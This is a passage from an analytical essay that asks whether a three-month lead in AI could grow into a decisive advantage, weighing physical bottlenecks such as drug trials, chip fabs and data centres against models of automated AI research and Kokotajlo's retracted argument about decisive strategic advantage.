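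These numbers would fit Amdahl's law if writing code made up about 36 percent of the work behind a release. Making that share 2.8 times as fast makes the whole process 1.3 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, releases would rise by only about 56 percent. This calculation is rough, because 180 percent is the top of a range and more coding activity doesn't necessarily mean faster coding. But it shows how agents could write far more code without changing much for the people who use it.

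Software does much more of the checking in mathematics, but preparing a proof for machine checking can take a lot of extra work. An earlier OpenAI disproof of an Erdős conjecture was 18 pages in English but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because nobody had yet written one of the results it relied on in Lean. Somebody also has to confirm that the problem stated in Lean matches the original.

Checking a proof can take longer than finding it. The agents found the Navier–Stokes proof in less than four days, and OpenAI published it on September 8. Twenty-eight days later, on October 6, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean version did not match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, so the mismatch is probably not fatal.

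People can also accept a proof without fully understanding it. Five physicists accepted the Yang–Mills proof 15 days after OpenAI announced it. They had checked that its Lean version addressed the right problem, but said they did not fully understand the 1,147-page written version. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had confirmed every step, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Alpöge says he does not yet fully understand the argument, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026).

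This bothers mathematicians a great deal because they want to know why a theorem is true, but it may not bother a developer trying to extend its lead. If a checker confirms that a new algorithm is correct and a test shows that it runs faster, the developer can use it the same day.

### Which limits would remain with AGI?

AGI would make the biggest difference to human review. If the about 10,000 people who worked at the leading AI developers in 2025 had to check the output of the 10 million worker-years in the example, each would have a thousand worker-years of it to check. AGI agents could check it instead. They could also choose the problems and combine the ideas of different groups, as OpenAI's staff did in September. A developer would allow this only if it trusted its agents. Otherwise it could limit them to work that software can verify, but that would rule out most strategy and much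 product design.

Coordination would probably become easier too, especially if agents learned to share knowledge as directly as predicted in the essay on automated firms. Shared errors are harder to fix. More capable agents would make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes might be too subtle for people or weaker models to notice. Training several different models would help, but it would use computing power that the developer could have used to run more agents.

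Even with AGI, developers would have to wait for programs to compile, for machines to run large tests on, and for other companies to decide whether to buy something. Suppose waiting for users' reactions to early versions takes up 20 percent of a year-long software project. Even if AGI did everything else instantly, the project would take at least 73 days. To finish in 28 days, the developer would have to release the product without learning what its users think, or choose a goal that needs no outside users, such as faster software for its own data centres or better methods for training AI.

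## Which goals would still take months or years in the physical world?

Most goals that could give a country or company lasting power involve physical things as well as software. Millions of agents could probably design a drug, a chip factory or a robot within weeks, but somebody would still have to test or build it. Even if little went wrong, a new drug would probably take most of a year, a chip factory about a year and a half, and millions of robots at least a year. Projects that reuse existing buildings and equipment are the main exception, and some of these might take only a few months.

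### Why thinking faster is not enough

The technology writer Kevin Kelly coined the word "thinkism" for the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems. In a 2008 essay of that name on his blog, The Technium, he imagines that an AI smarter than any human appears on February 12, 2045, and says "not much" happens the next day. The AI could read everything ever written about ageing without learning how cells age, because nobody has yet done the necessary experiments. Experiments on living things take days, months or years to give results. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider to learn anything new about subatomic particles.

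Kelly's conclusion that his readers can relax doesn't follow, because agents could run thousands of month-long experiments at once, and a year of that might change medicine a great deal. One of his examples also looks weaker now. He quotes a prediction that an AI would solve protein folding for artificial proteins within hours, and treats it as typical thinkism. The AI system AlphaFold has since become so good at predicting protein shapes that its creators won a Nobel Prize. However, AlphaFold learned from structures that scientists had spent decades measuring, so Kelly was right that the data had to come first.

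Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), asks how much more intelligence would help with a given task. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and hiring more pilots does little good once it has run out of planes. In the same way, he argues, the returns to intelligence fall when something else is scarce. He lists five things that could hold back even a very intelligent AI:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals, machines and people respond at their own pace, and many experiments build on earlier ones.
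- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead, however clever they are.
- **People.** Laws, habits and governments change slowly.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for instance.

Amodei guesses that his "country of geniuses", which is a higher bar than AGI, could achieve the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. He thinks so partly because some discoveries have needed a new idea rather than more data. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a defence system in bacteria, since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to realise that it could edit genes.

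He is very sceptical that AI could achieve 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments have to be done one after another. For example, five rounds of two-month animal experiments take at least ten months.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei expects intelligence to find ways round many of these bottlenecks over time, for example by developing laboratory methods that replace animal experiments. Such methods would take time to develop, so they would help more over ten years than during a lead of a few months.

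### An enzyme search that took 21 hours

Anthropic formed a biology research group in the spring of 2026, and its first result suggests which steps agents can speed up. In September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reported that Claude agents had made a discovery with only high-level direction from the company's scientists. About 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and picked out 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed a row of short, repeating pieces of DNA in viruses that infect bacteria, beside the genes for one of these enzymes and an unknown protein.

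The same search would reportedly have taken an expert weeks or even months, which seems about right. The agents processed 210 million tokens, according to Financial Express' *Claude discovers new gene-editing tool in 21 hours*. GPT-5 used 100,000 to one million tokens for each hour of human work on METR's software tasks. At that rate, the search would equal 210 to 2,100 hours of human work, or between five weeks and a year of full-time work.

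People did all the laboratory experiments. They made the system and confirmed that the repeats produce distinct short RNAs, but Anthropic still doesn't know what the system does. Amodei told the UN Security Council that it might become a new way of editing genes. Scientists will have to do more experiments to find out, and a faster search of the database cannot replace those experiments.

Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes how much of the discovery was Claude's. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the announced finding matched the team's work. Mestre says the team has studied the enzyme system for four years and regularly used Anthropic's models for three, according to Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim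 sistemin arkasındaki gerçek*. The team has not published its findings. Mestre asks whether Claude reached the result by its own reasoning or was partly guided by the team's work. Anthropic replies that it knows of no earlier publication describing the system, that it did not train Claude on users' input, and that its biologists cannot see records of that input.

The public evidence doesn't settle whether Claude drew on the Copenhagen work. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, and that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeats and the extra protein as parts of a larger system. A Stanford team had also independently described a comparable but distinct system, which makes it more plausible that Claude could have found this one without help. But if Claude did draw on the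 Copenhagen work, the 21 hours leave out years of human research.

### Testing a new drug

Agents could speed up some stages of drug development much more than others. They could search the literature, choose a target in the body and design thousands of candidate molecules within days. A laboratory then has to make the best candidates and try them on cells, which can take days or weeks per round. Animal experiments can take months, and trials in people often take years.

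Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks they arguably should have taken about two. But researchers had already been developing the mRNA method for years. The disease was also spreading quickly, so the trials soon had enough infections to compare vaccinated and unvaccinated participants.

Suppose a vaccine trial needs 150 infections among its unvaccinated volunteers to give a clear result. If 1 percent of them catch the disease each month, 15,000 unvaccinated volunteers would produce that many infections in a month. If only 0.1 percent catch it each month, the trial would need either ten months or 150,000 unvaccinated volunteers. Adding volunteers can shorten some trials, but not those meant to detect long-term harm.

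Better drugs would shorten trials too. Amodei points out that the average cancer drug extends life by only a few months and has serious side effects, so its developers need huge studies to show it is worth taking. If agents designed a drug that cured most patients, a much smaller and shorter trial could show that it works.

Amodei expects a drug that works well to take about a year from start to finish, and expects developers to need a few attempts to find one. Nine months to a year is therefore a reasonable minimum for a drug with a large, quick effect. A developer could try several drugs in parallel, but if each attempt depended on the results of the last, three attempts would take about three years. Drugs against ageing or other slow processes would take longer, unless scientists found an early sign that reliably predicted the later benefit.

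### Building a chip factory

A developer that wants more computing power than the world's chip factories, or fabs, can supply has to build another fab. According to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*, this takes about 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States. The figures come from Exyte, a company that designs and builds fabs. Construction starts in the sixth month in Taiwan and takes 13 months, while in the United States it starts in the fourteenth month and takes 24. Taiwan is faster partly because it grants permits sooner and its construction crews work around the clock.

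A finished fab does not produce chips in volume straight away. The 38 months for an American fab run from permits and design until the fab can start producing wafers, the silicon discs that become chips, according to Semiconductor Digest. Engineers then have to get the process working reliably. Shilov's *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building in the US* describes a fab that could be fully equipped in the second half of 2027, begin trial production in 2028 and reach volume production in 2029.

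The fab also needs about 2,000 machines, and toolmakers such as ASML and Applied Materials have long backlogs. They would have to expand their own factories to deliver much sooner. A government could take machines that other fabs had ordered, which would speed up one project by delaying others.

Suppose agents finish the design in a week, the government grants every permit that day, and all the machines arrive on time. Construction at Taiwan's pace would still take 13 months. If agents also cut the time from finished fab to volume production to about six months, the whole project would take a little over a year and a half, or two and a half years at the American construction pace.

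RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a research report by the economist Tobias Sytsma, gives longer times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip fabrication and 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centres. One of its sources for fabs is the Tom's Hardware article with Exyte's figures, but nothing in that article comes close to 6.5 years. Its figure of 38 months for the United States is near the bottom of RAND's range, and its figures of 19 months for Taiwan and 23 for Singapore and Malaysia are well below it.

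RAND uses this range to estimate how quickly a follower could close a gap in hardware. According to Semiconductor Digest, China builds fabs almost as efficiently as Taiwan, so RAND's range may overstate how long an American lead in hardware would last, though China would still need the machines to equip its fabs.

RAND's range for data centres holds up better. Epoch AI tracks the largest ones with satellite images and permits, and finds that they take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). The fastest of five gigawatt-scale sites, xAI's Colossus 2, was meant to reach that size in 12 months, Quartz (2026) reports. (A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear power plant.) Epoch AI counts from the first visible construction work, so its figures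 leave out much of the earlier planning. It also assumes by default that 150 days pass between finishing a building's roof and switching the building on, which alone is more than five times 28 days.

Waiting for electricity could push a project towards the top of RAND's range. Getting a power connection took 12 to 18 months in 2022 and now takes four years or more, according to Electrical Contractor's *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center*, and most manufacturers take two to four years to deliver a large transformer. A site that already has power can avoid much of this wait. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* expects OpenAI's data centre in Lordstown, Ohio, to use the grid connection of an existing Foxconn plant. Lordstown has since banned further data centres, so agents would have to persuade the town to lift the ban before building another one there.

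### Directing workers and replacing experiments

Today's construction times reflect how people organise the work, and agents might organise it much better. *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* shows that some of the American delay is a choice, since builders there could also work at night. Tom's Hardware's *US chip fab construction is among the slowest in the world* reports on a study that attributes much of the delay to regulation. A government that believed its national survival was at stake could remove many of these rules quickly.

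Agents could also direct human workers through phones or headsets. *The Industrial Explosion*, a note from the research organisation Forethought, describes this as the first of three stages in a rapid expansion of industry. An agent could watch through a headset's camera, tell an inexperienced worker which pipe to connect next, and check the result at once. If a delivery was late, other agents could immediately give everyone on the site other work. Forethought argues that labour directed this way could increase physical output tenfold within a few years.

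This could help a lot with construction, where experienced workers are often scarce, but it would not fit a year's work into a month. Building a fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of work. The three million agents in the earlier example would do at least 500 times as much work in 28 days, but none of it would be physical. About 156,000 people would each have to work eight hours a day on the same site to put in 35 million hours in that time. They would get in each other's way and would still have to wait for concrete to set.

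Simulation could remove another kind of delay. Herbert Blaschitz, an executive at Exyte, recommends building a complete digital model of a fab before construction starts, so that engineers find problems while they are still cheap to fix. Amodei hopes that better models of cells and animals, or even simulations, will predict how drugs affect people and reduce the number of trials. Kelly accepts that simulations can run much faster than the things they imitate, but argues that scientists still have to test them against the real process, which takes as long as it always does.

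His argument applies most strongly to something new. Engineers understand airflow through a building well enough to trust a simulation of it, but nobody understands the human body that well. A simulated patient is least reliable for a drug that works in a new way. A developer could save months by skipping the tests, but might then produce millions of doses of a harmful drug.

### Producing weapons and robots

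A country can increase production fastest when it already makes the product. It can add shifts within weeks and keep raising output until it runs short of parts. A new weapon or robot takes longer because engineers have to build and test prototypes, factories have to install new tooling, and suppliers have to make motors, batteries and sensors in much larger numbers. Agents could design several versions in parallel and find some mistakes early, but a fault that appears only after a month of use would still take a month of testing to find.

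Converting existing factories saves the time it takes to build new ones. American carmakers stopped producing civilian cars in February 1942 and switched to tanks, engines and aircraft. Mass production still took time, especially in new factories. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in the spring of 1941 and finished its first bombers there in the autumn of 1942, but did not reach a rate of about one bomber an hour until 1944.

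xAI says that it converted a former Electrolux factory in Memphis into a data centre in 122 days, after being told that building one would take 24 months. The claim appears in *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a slide deck by the investment firm BOND. xAI's account suggests that normal schedules can be much longer than the physical minimum. It is a weaker guide to making weapons, because xAI was installing computers that other companies had already built.

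In the AI 2027 scenario, superintelligent AI leads a similar effort. Factories switch to making robots, AI systems direct the human workers, and production reaches about a million robots a month within about a year. This would be far faster than Ford managed with bombers. Even in this very optimistic scenario, mass production would start long after a three-month lead had run out, unless the follower fell further behind.

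Robots that build robots could eventually remove the limit set by human labour. In Forethought's second stage, AI-directed robots do all the physical work and the whole system of robots and factories can copy itself about once a year, using current physical technology. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gets a similar figure from data on American industry, estimating that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. (Whether a single country could outgrow the rest of the world this way is a separate question.)

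Doubling every year would be extremely fast for an economy, but it makes little difference within weeks. The number of robots would grow by about 5 percent in 28 days and 19 percent in three months. Growing from 10,000 robots to 10 million would take ten years. Converting car factories first would shorten this considerably, because growth would start from a much larger number of robots.

The estimate also assumes that everything the robots need can double at the same rate. If the number of robots doubles in a year but new transformers take two to four years to arrive, many robots will stand idle for lack of electricity. Robots could build more transformer factories, but building and equipping them would also take time.

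Forethought's third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines assemble materials and make copies of themselves within days or weeks. If they doubled every week, they would multiply sixteenfold in four weeks. This is the only kind of physical production that could grow much during a short lead. But nobody has built such machines, and inventing them would take many experiments of the kind Kelly and Amodei describe. A developer would probably need a lead of years, or an unexpectedly easy route, to build them before anyone else.

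### Which goals fit into weeks, months and years?

The times below assume that agents do all the thinking, that governments cooperate, and that few steps have to be repeated.

| Weeks | Months | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Searching existing data for drugs or enzymes | Testing a drug with a large, quick effect (about 9 to 12) | Testing drugs for slow diseases |
| Designing a drug, factory or robot | Turning an empty factory into a data centre, with equipment ready (about 4) | Building a chip factory (at least 1.5) |
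| First tests on cells | Animal experiments | Building most gigawatt-scale data centres (just over 1 to 3.6) |
| Adding shifts to existing weapons production | Switching factories to simple weapons | Producing millions of new robots (at least 1) |

A leader would therefore have few new physical products after its first three months, even if its agents had designed thousands. But this delay doesn't necessarily help the follower, which has to go through the same steps. If both need a year and a half to build a fab, a leader that starts three months earlier will also finish three months earlier.

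A follower could overtake the leader by building faster. A leader that started a fab at the American pace would need 38 months. A follower that started three months later but built at Taiwan's pace would finish 16 months before the leader.

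## Would automated AI research widen a three-month lead?

If AI agents took over AI research, the leader's systems would probably pull further ahead of the follower's, but the follower would not necessarily need more time to catch up. A three-month lead could make the leader's AI less than twice as good as the follower's or about 90 times as good, depending on how fast both are improving. Whether AI would ever improve fast enough to produce a 90-fold gap is very uncertain.

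### The feedback loop

AI can speed up its own progress by improving software, by designing better chips or by helping to produce more chips, as Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) explain in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* The two chip loops run through factories, so they would contribute little within three months. The software loop needs no new hardware:

1. A developer trains a model that can do everything its own researchers do, and runs as many copies as its chips allow.
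2. The copies find better software, which here includes training methods, data, the structure of the model and the tools around it.
3. With the better software, the same chips can run more copies, or more capable ones.
4. This stronger workforce looks for the next improvement.

A model could start this loop before it counts as AGI, because it only has to be good at AI research.

The first AI research workforce could do much less than its size suggests. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, point out that each copy might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Better software would soon reduce the thinking time needed. Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of AI software now doubles about every six months,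 and guess that full automation might shorten this to a month or two.

What happens next depends on how quickly the easy discoveries run out.

### When the loop accelerates

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a company that starts with one AGI, which writes one research paper a month. The papers show how to run AGIs with less compute, so each time efficiency doubles, the company's chips can run twice as many. The first doubling takes two papers. Later doublings take more because the easiest ideas are gone.

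| Doubling of efficiency | Papers needed if ideas get harder quickly | Time | Papers needed if ideas get harder slowly | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| Second | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Third | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |

If each doubling of efficiency needs three times as many papers as the last, a workforce that only doubles each time can't keep up, and progress slows. If each needs only one and a half times as many, progress speeds up, and an endless series of doublings would fit within the first eight months. Efficiency can't become infinite, so some physical limit would stop the process first.

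In general, whether progress accelerates depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, growth is exponential if r is exactly 1, and progress slows down if r is below 1.

Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month. With an r of 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency still rises about 30-fold in a little under a year. With an r of 3, the next four take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days, and the whole series, continued indefinitely, adds up to about 81 days. The leader would then reach the limit, whatever it is, before a rival three months behind had fully automated its research.

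In both cases, ideas get harder to find. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) likewise argues that progress in technology in general can speed up in calendar time while improvements take more and more work, provided that the amount of work people and machines can do grows even faster.

The condition also follows from a standard model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) apply to AI in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*:

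**speed of improvement = L^λ × A^(1 − β)**

Here A is software efficiency and L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way or duplicate work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, L rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ − β), so growth speeds up only if λ is larger than β, which means the ratio r = λ ÷ β is above 1.

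How much a workforce of millions would speed up research depends heavily on λ in this formula. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many agents make research only ten times as fast. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI (cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, 2026), Phil Trammell argues that limits on parallel work could delay runaway growth even after AI has automated research.

### Estimates of r

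Nobody can observe r for automated research yet, so Eth and Davidson estimate it from human research, comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. The best of these estimates, Epoch AI's for image recognition, is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's central estimates for other kinds of software are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems.

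Eth and Davidson then adjust for what these numbers leave out. Most measure how much less computing power a task needs and don't count the ability to do new tasks. Different kinds of improvement, such as better training and better tools, also multiply each other. Including these effects, they put r between about 1 and 4. They then reduce this to between 0.5 and 2, because the historical gains came while researchers had more computing power every year.

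The middle of that last range is 1, so the evidence is compatible with both columns of the table. Eth and Davidson conclude that an explosion is "at least decently likely" if nobody prevents it. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulate this with a model that also includes the limits of software and the diminishing returns to parallel labour. They estimate a 60 percent chance that automated research would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and a 20 percent chance that it would fit more than ten.

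These percentages depend heavily on judgement. In their 2025 article *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue that such estimates rest on weak data and on models that may omit something important. They find the evidence for an r above 1 suggestive but very uncertain. The number of researchers in a field is a particularly poor measure of research effort if much of the field's progress came from computing power.

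### Do experiments need more chips?

An agent with an idea for a better training method usually has to test it by training a model. If a developer has a million agents and no more chips than before, most of the agents may spend their time waiting for chips. Experiments accounted for about 90 percent of OpenAI's spending on research and development computing in 2024, and the final training of its models for only 10 percent, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

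Eth and Davidson think agents could find ways round this shortage. More efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments. Agents could also learn about large models from small ones, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Agents could catch mistakes before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the answer is clear, and work more on tools and instructions, which take little computing power to test.

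But small experiments may be a poor guide to the improvements that matter most. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), whose results Cunningham and colleagues report, estimate that better methods made the main phase of training about 2.5 times as efficient each year for the largest models, but only 1.5 times for small ones. Some methods that seem to be pure software progress may therefore improve efficiency only when used with more chips.

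Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case. Suppose T is the computing power used for training, A is the quality of the software, and capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of T and A. If T stays at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. In this case, a leader with a fixed data centre would soon stop improving, however good its agents were. The real relationship is unlikely to be this strict. Another possible explanation for the results is that researchers found methods for large models only because they expected to have more chips each year, and could find methods for a fixed number of chips if they had to.

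No study has settled which explanation is right. Whitfill and Wu (2025) used changes in wages and computing prices to estimate how well researchers can substitute for experiments, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. A better test would randomly assign different amounts of labour and computing power to teams at an AI company and compare their results. This would be expensive, though using agents instead of human workers could make it cheaper.

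Training time is a separate obstacle, and it matters for a three-month lead because the main training run of a leading model can take months. If each generation takes two months to train, the leader can finish only one generation and half of the next before the follower reaches the leader's starting point. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. For example, a 30-fold gain could cut a two-month run to about 20 days and still leave a tenfold gain for a bigger model. This works only if the agents can first make such gains without waiting for several long training runs.

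### How far automation has gone

AI already does much of the work of building AI. In its September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic based these figures on ratings by its own models.

But Anthropic's research has sped up much less than these numbers might suggest. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote in its August Risk Report that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled its pace. Its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 also reports no sustained doubling.

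The two findings are consistent. By Amdahl's law, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast even if the 26 percent of the work that Claude led took no time. Claude also helps with the rest, but people have become the slow step in some of it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review is now the constraint at Anthropic.

Other measures, collected by Cunningham and colleagues, give a wider range of speedups. Technical workers in a METR survey said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff put their own gain at about four times, which Cunningham and colleagues warn is very likely an overestimate. The amount of code that Anthropic's engineers merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but lines of code are an even weaker guide to productivity.

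Writing code was never the hardest part of research to automate, but AI is also improving at other parts. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had almost no room left to improve fifteen months later. Anthropic also compared models' research decisions with people's. Models from 2025 made the better decision half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026.

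Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate how close AI research is to a self-sustaining acceleration, which would continue without more human researchers or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, and multiply three quantities. If the product is more than 1, progress accelerates by itself.

- **The return to research.** Software efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the ratio of their growth rates is about 1.
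- **The effect of efficiency on capability.** From data on how computing power affects the index, they estimate this at about 6.5.
- **The effect of capability on research effort.** This is the least certain of the three.

With the first two at 1 and 6.5, the third has to be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index must add about 15 percent to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores about one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

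Claude Opus 4.8 also scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had little measurable effect on engineers' productivity. If their productivity has since risen fourfold, each point added about 9 percent. The increase would have had to be about ninefold to reach the threshold. If research effort only doubled over those 16 points, which is closer to Anthropic's view of its pace, each point added about 4 percent.

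On this evidence, the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but it is closer than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year. With that figure and everything else the same, the threshold would be about 7 percent, below the 9 percent average. The gain per point could also have risen recently. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, each of those added about 19 percent.

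Agents may also accelerate only some kinds of progress. If training has two parts that cost the same and agents can improve only one, they can at most halve the total cost, by the logic of Amdahl's law. Progress would speed up and then stall until agents could improve the other part. Agents might also get much better at writing efficient code without getting much better at strategy or biology, and the lead would then grow mainly in AI research.

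Forecasts of how soon AI might automate AI research varied widely. In a small METR study in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that growth in effective computing power, which combines hardware and software efficiency, would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 percent. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Clark and the study's participants were forecasting different events, so both sets of estimates could be reasonable.

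### What happens to the three months

Suppose two developers improve in exactly the same way, but one started three months later. If capability doubles every D months, then:

**leader's capability ÷ follower's capability = 2^(3 ÷ D)**

| Capability doubles every | The leader is ahead by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 |
| 4 months | 1.7 |
| 1 month | 8 |
| 2 weeks | about 90 |

If AI capability doubles every four months, a three-month lead keeps the leader 1.7 times ahead for as long as both developers continue at that rate. With a doubling every two weeks, the same lead amounts to six and a half doublings, which puts the leader about 90 times ahead. If capability means how many equally good agents a given set of chips can run, the leader could then run three million agents on the same number of chips that the follower would need to run about 33,000.

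The ratio stays the same in each row because growth is exponential. On an accelerating path it rises. The simplest such path is hyperbolic:

**C = 1 ÷ (T − t)**

Here C is capability, t is the current date and T is the date on which the formula would give infinite capability. An AI that is twice as capable has twice the growth rate. The follower's capability is 1 ÷ (T − t + 3 months), so the two developers would look almost equal for most of the race. Two years before T, the leader is ahead by a factor of 27 ÷ 24, or about 1.1. The factor is 2 three months before T and about 11 nine days before.

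How much a three-month lead grows depends heavily on r. Suppose the company with the single AGI has a rival that starts three months later. If ideas get harder slowly, after seven months the leader has completed seven doublings and the follower two, so the leader is 32 times ahead. If ideas get harder quickly, the leader has completed two doublings by then and the follower one. In that second case, both have completed four after two years, and the lead has almost no practical value.

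In all these examples, the follower reaches the leader's current level exactly three months later, however large the capability lead becomes. The leader's biggest advantage may also be brief. When the leader reaches a limit that better software cannot overcome, it stops improving, and the follower reaches the same limit three months later, unless the leader has used its advantage to prevent this.

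The lead, measured in time, grows only if the leader improves faster than the follower does at the same stage. Suppose the leader doubles its capability every two weeks, while the follower starts three months later and, with fewer chips for experiments, doubles every three weeks. The leader completes 13 doublings in six months. The follower completes its 13th six months after that, so the lead has grown from three months to six. If the follower could instead copy some of the leader's methods and double every ten days, the lead would shrink to less than six weeks.

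More chips can also make up for worse software, but they offset a shorter lag when software improves quickly. Parrack puts American computing power for AI at about nine times China's. If capability rises in proportion to both chips and software efficiency, a ninefold advantage in chips offsets about 13 months of software progress when efficiency doubles every four months, but only about six weeks when it doubles every two weeks. The advantage is larger than this if the chips also speed up research.

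### Kokotajlo's argument and his retraction

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote AI 2027, once argued that a short lead could be enough to gain a decisive strategic advantage, even without a sudden intelligence explosion. His essay *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) assumes that AI will be like the Industrial Revolution, with many competing projects, but 10 to 100 times faster.

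Kokotajlo argues by analogy with military history, though he writes that he is no historian. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thinks Germany in 1939 could probably have beaten the entire world of 1910. If a 30-year lead was enough to conquer the world then, and everything happens 10 to 100 times faster with AI, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough. He gives at least a 30 percent chance that a single project would gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a world.

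Kokotajlo used a simple model to answer the objection that, to widen its lead, one project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. In the model, each project makes discoveries and either publishes or hoards them. Everybody can use the published ones, but only the leader can use the ones it hoards. The leader therefore has more ideas to work with than any other project, even if the others together discover far more. If more ideas mean faster research, its advantage grows.

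He thought a leader could keep its secrets for long enough. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb, and DeepMind went for years without a profit while its parent company funded it. In his example, a one-year lead shrinks to six months, which he compares to 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. But at 10 to 100 times the speed, six months would equal 5 to 50 years, and the lower half of that range falls short of the 30 years he started from.

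A few months later, Kokotajlo noticed a more serious mistake, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He had treated a lead in ideas as if it were a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 100 ideas that the follower lacks, and the follower gains 400 ideas a year. The follower is three months behind. If research then becomes ten times faster, the follower gains 4,000 ideas a year. Even if the leader's advantage doubles to 200 ideas, the follower needs only 18 days to catch up, a fifth of the original lead.

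He compares the two projects to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. If both projects keep their discoveries to themselves, the distance between the cars grows, but the second still passes every point three seconds after the first. Published discoveries are like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. If the wind provides 90 percent of the first car's acceleration, the distance still grows slightly, but the time gap shrinks dramatically because the wind soon carries the second car over the ground that separated them.

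Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a period would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead in the twentieth century. He thinks this overturns his main argument, but he doesn't claim a decisive advantage is impossible.

His correction matters less if the leader's ability to dominate depends on how many ideas it has rather than how many months ahead it is. When a commenter raised this point, Kokotajlo replied "Maybe" and conceded that his model was "a bit janky". In the example, the leader ends up with twice as many secret ideas as before. If 200 secrets are enough to disable a rival's defences, it may not matter that the rival would have learned them 18 days later. But if the decisive weapon takes a year to build, an 18-day lead will hardly help.

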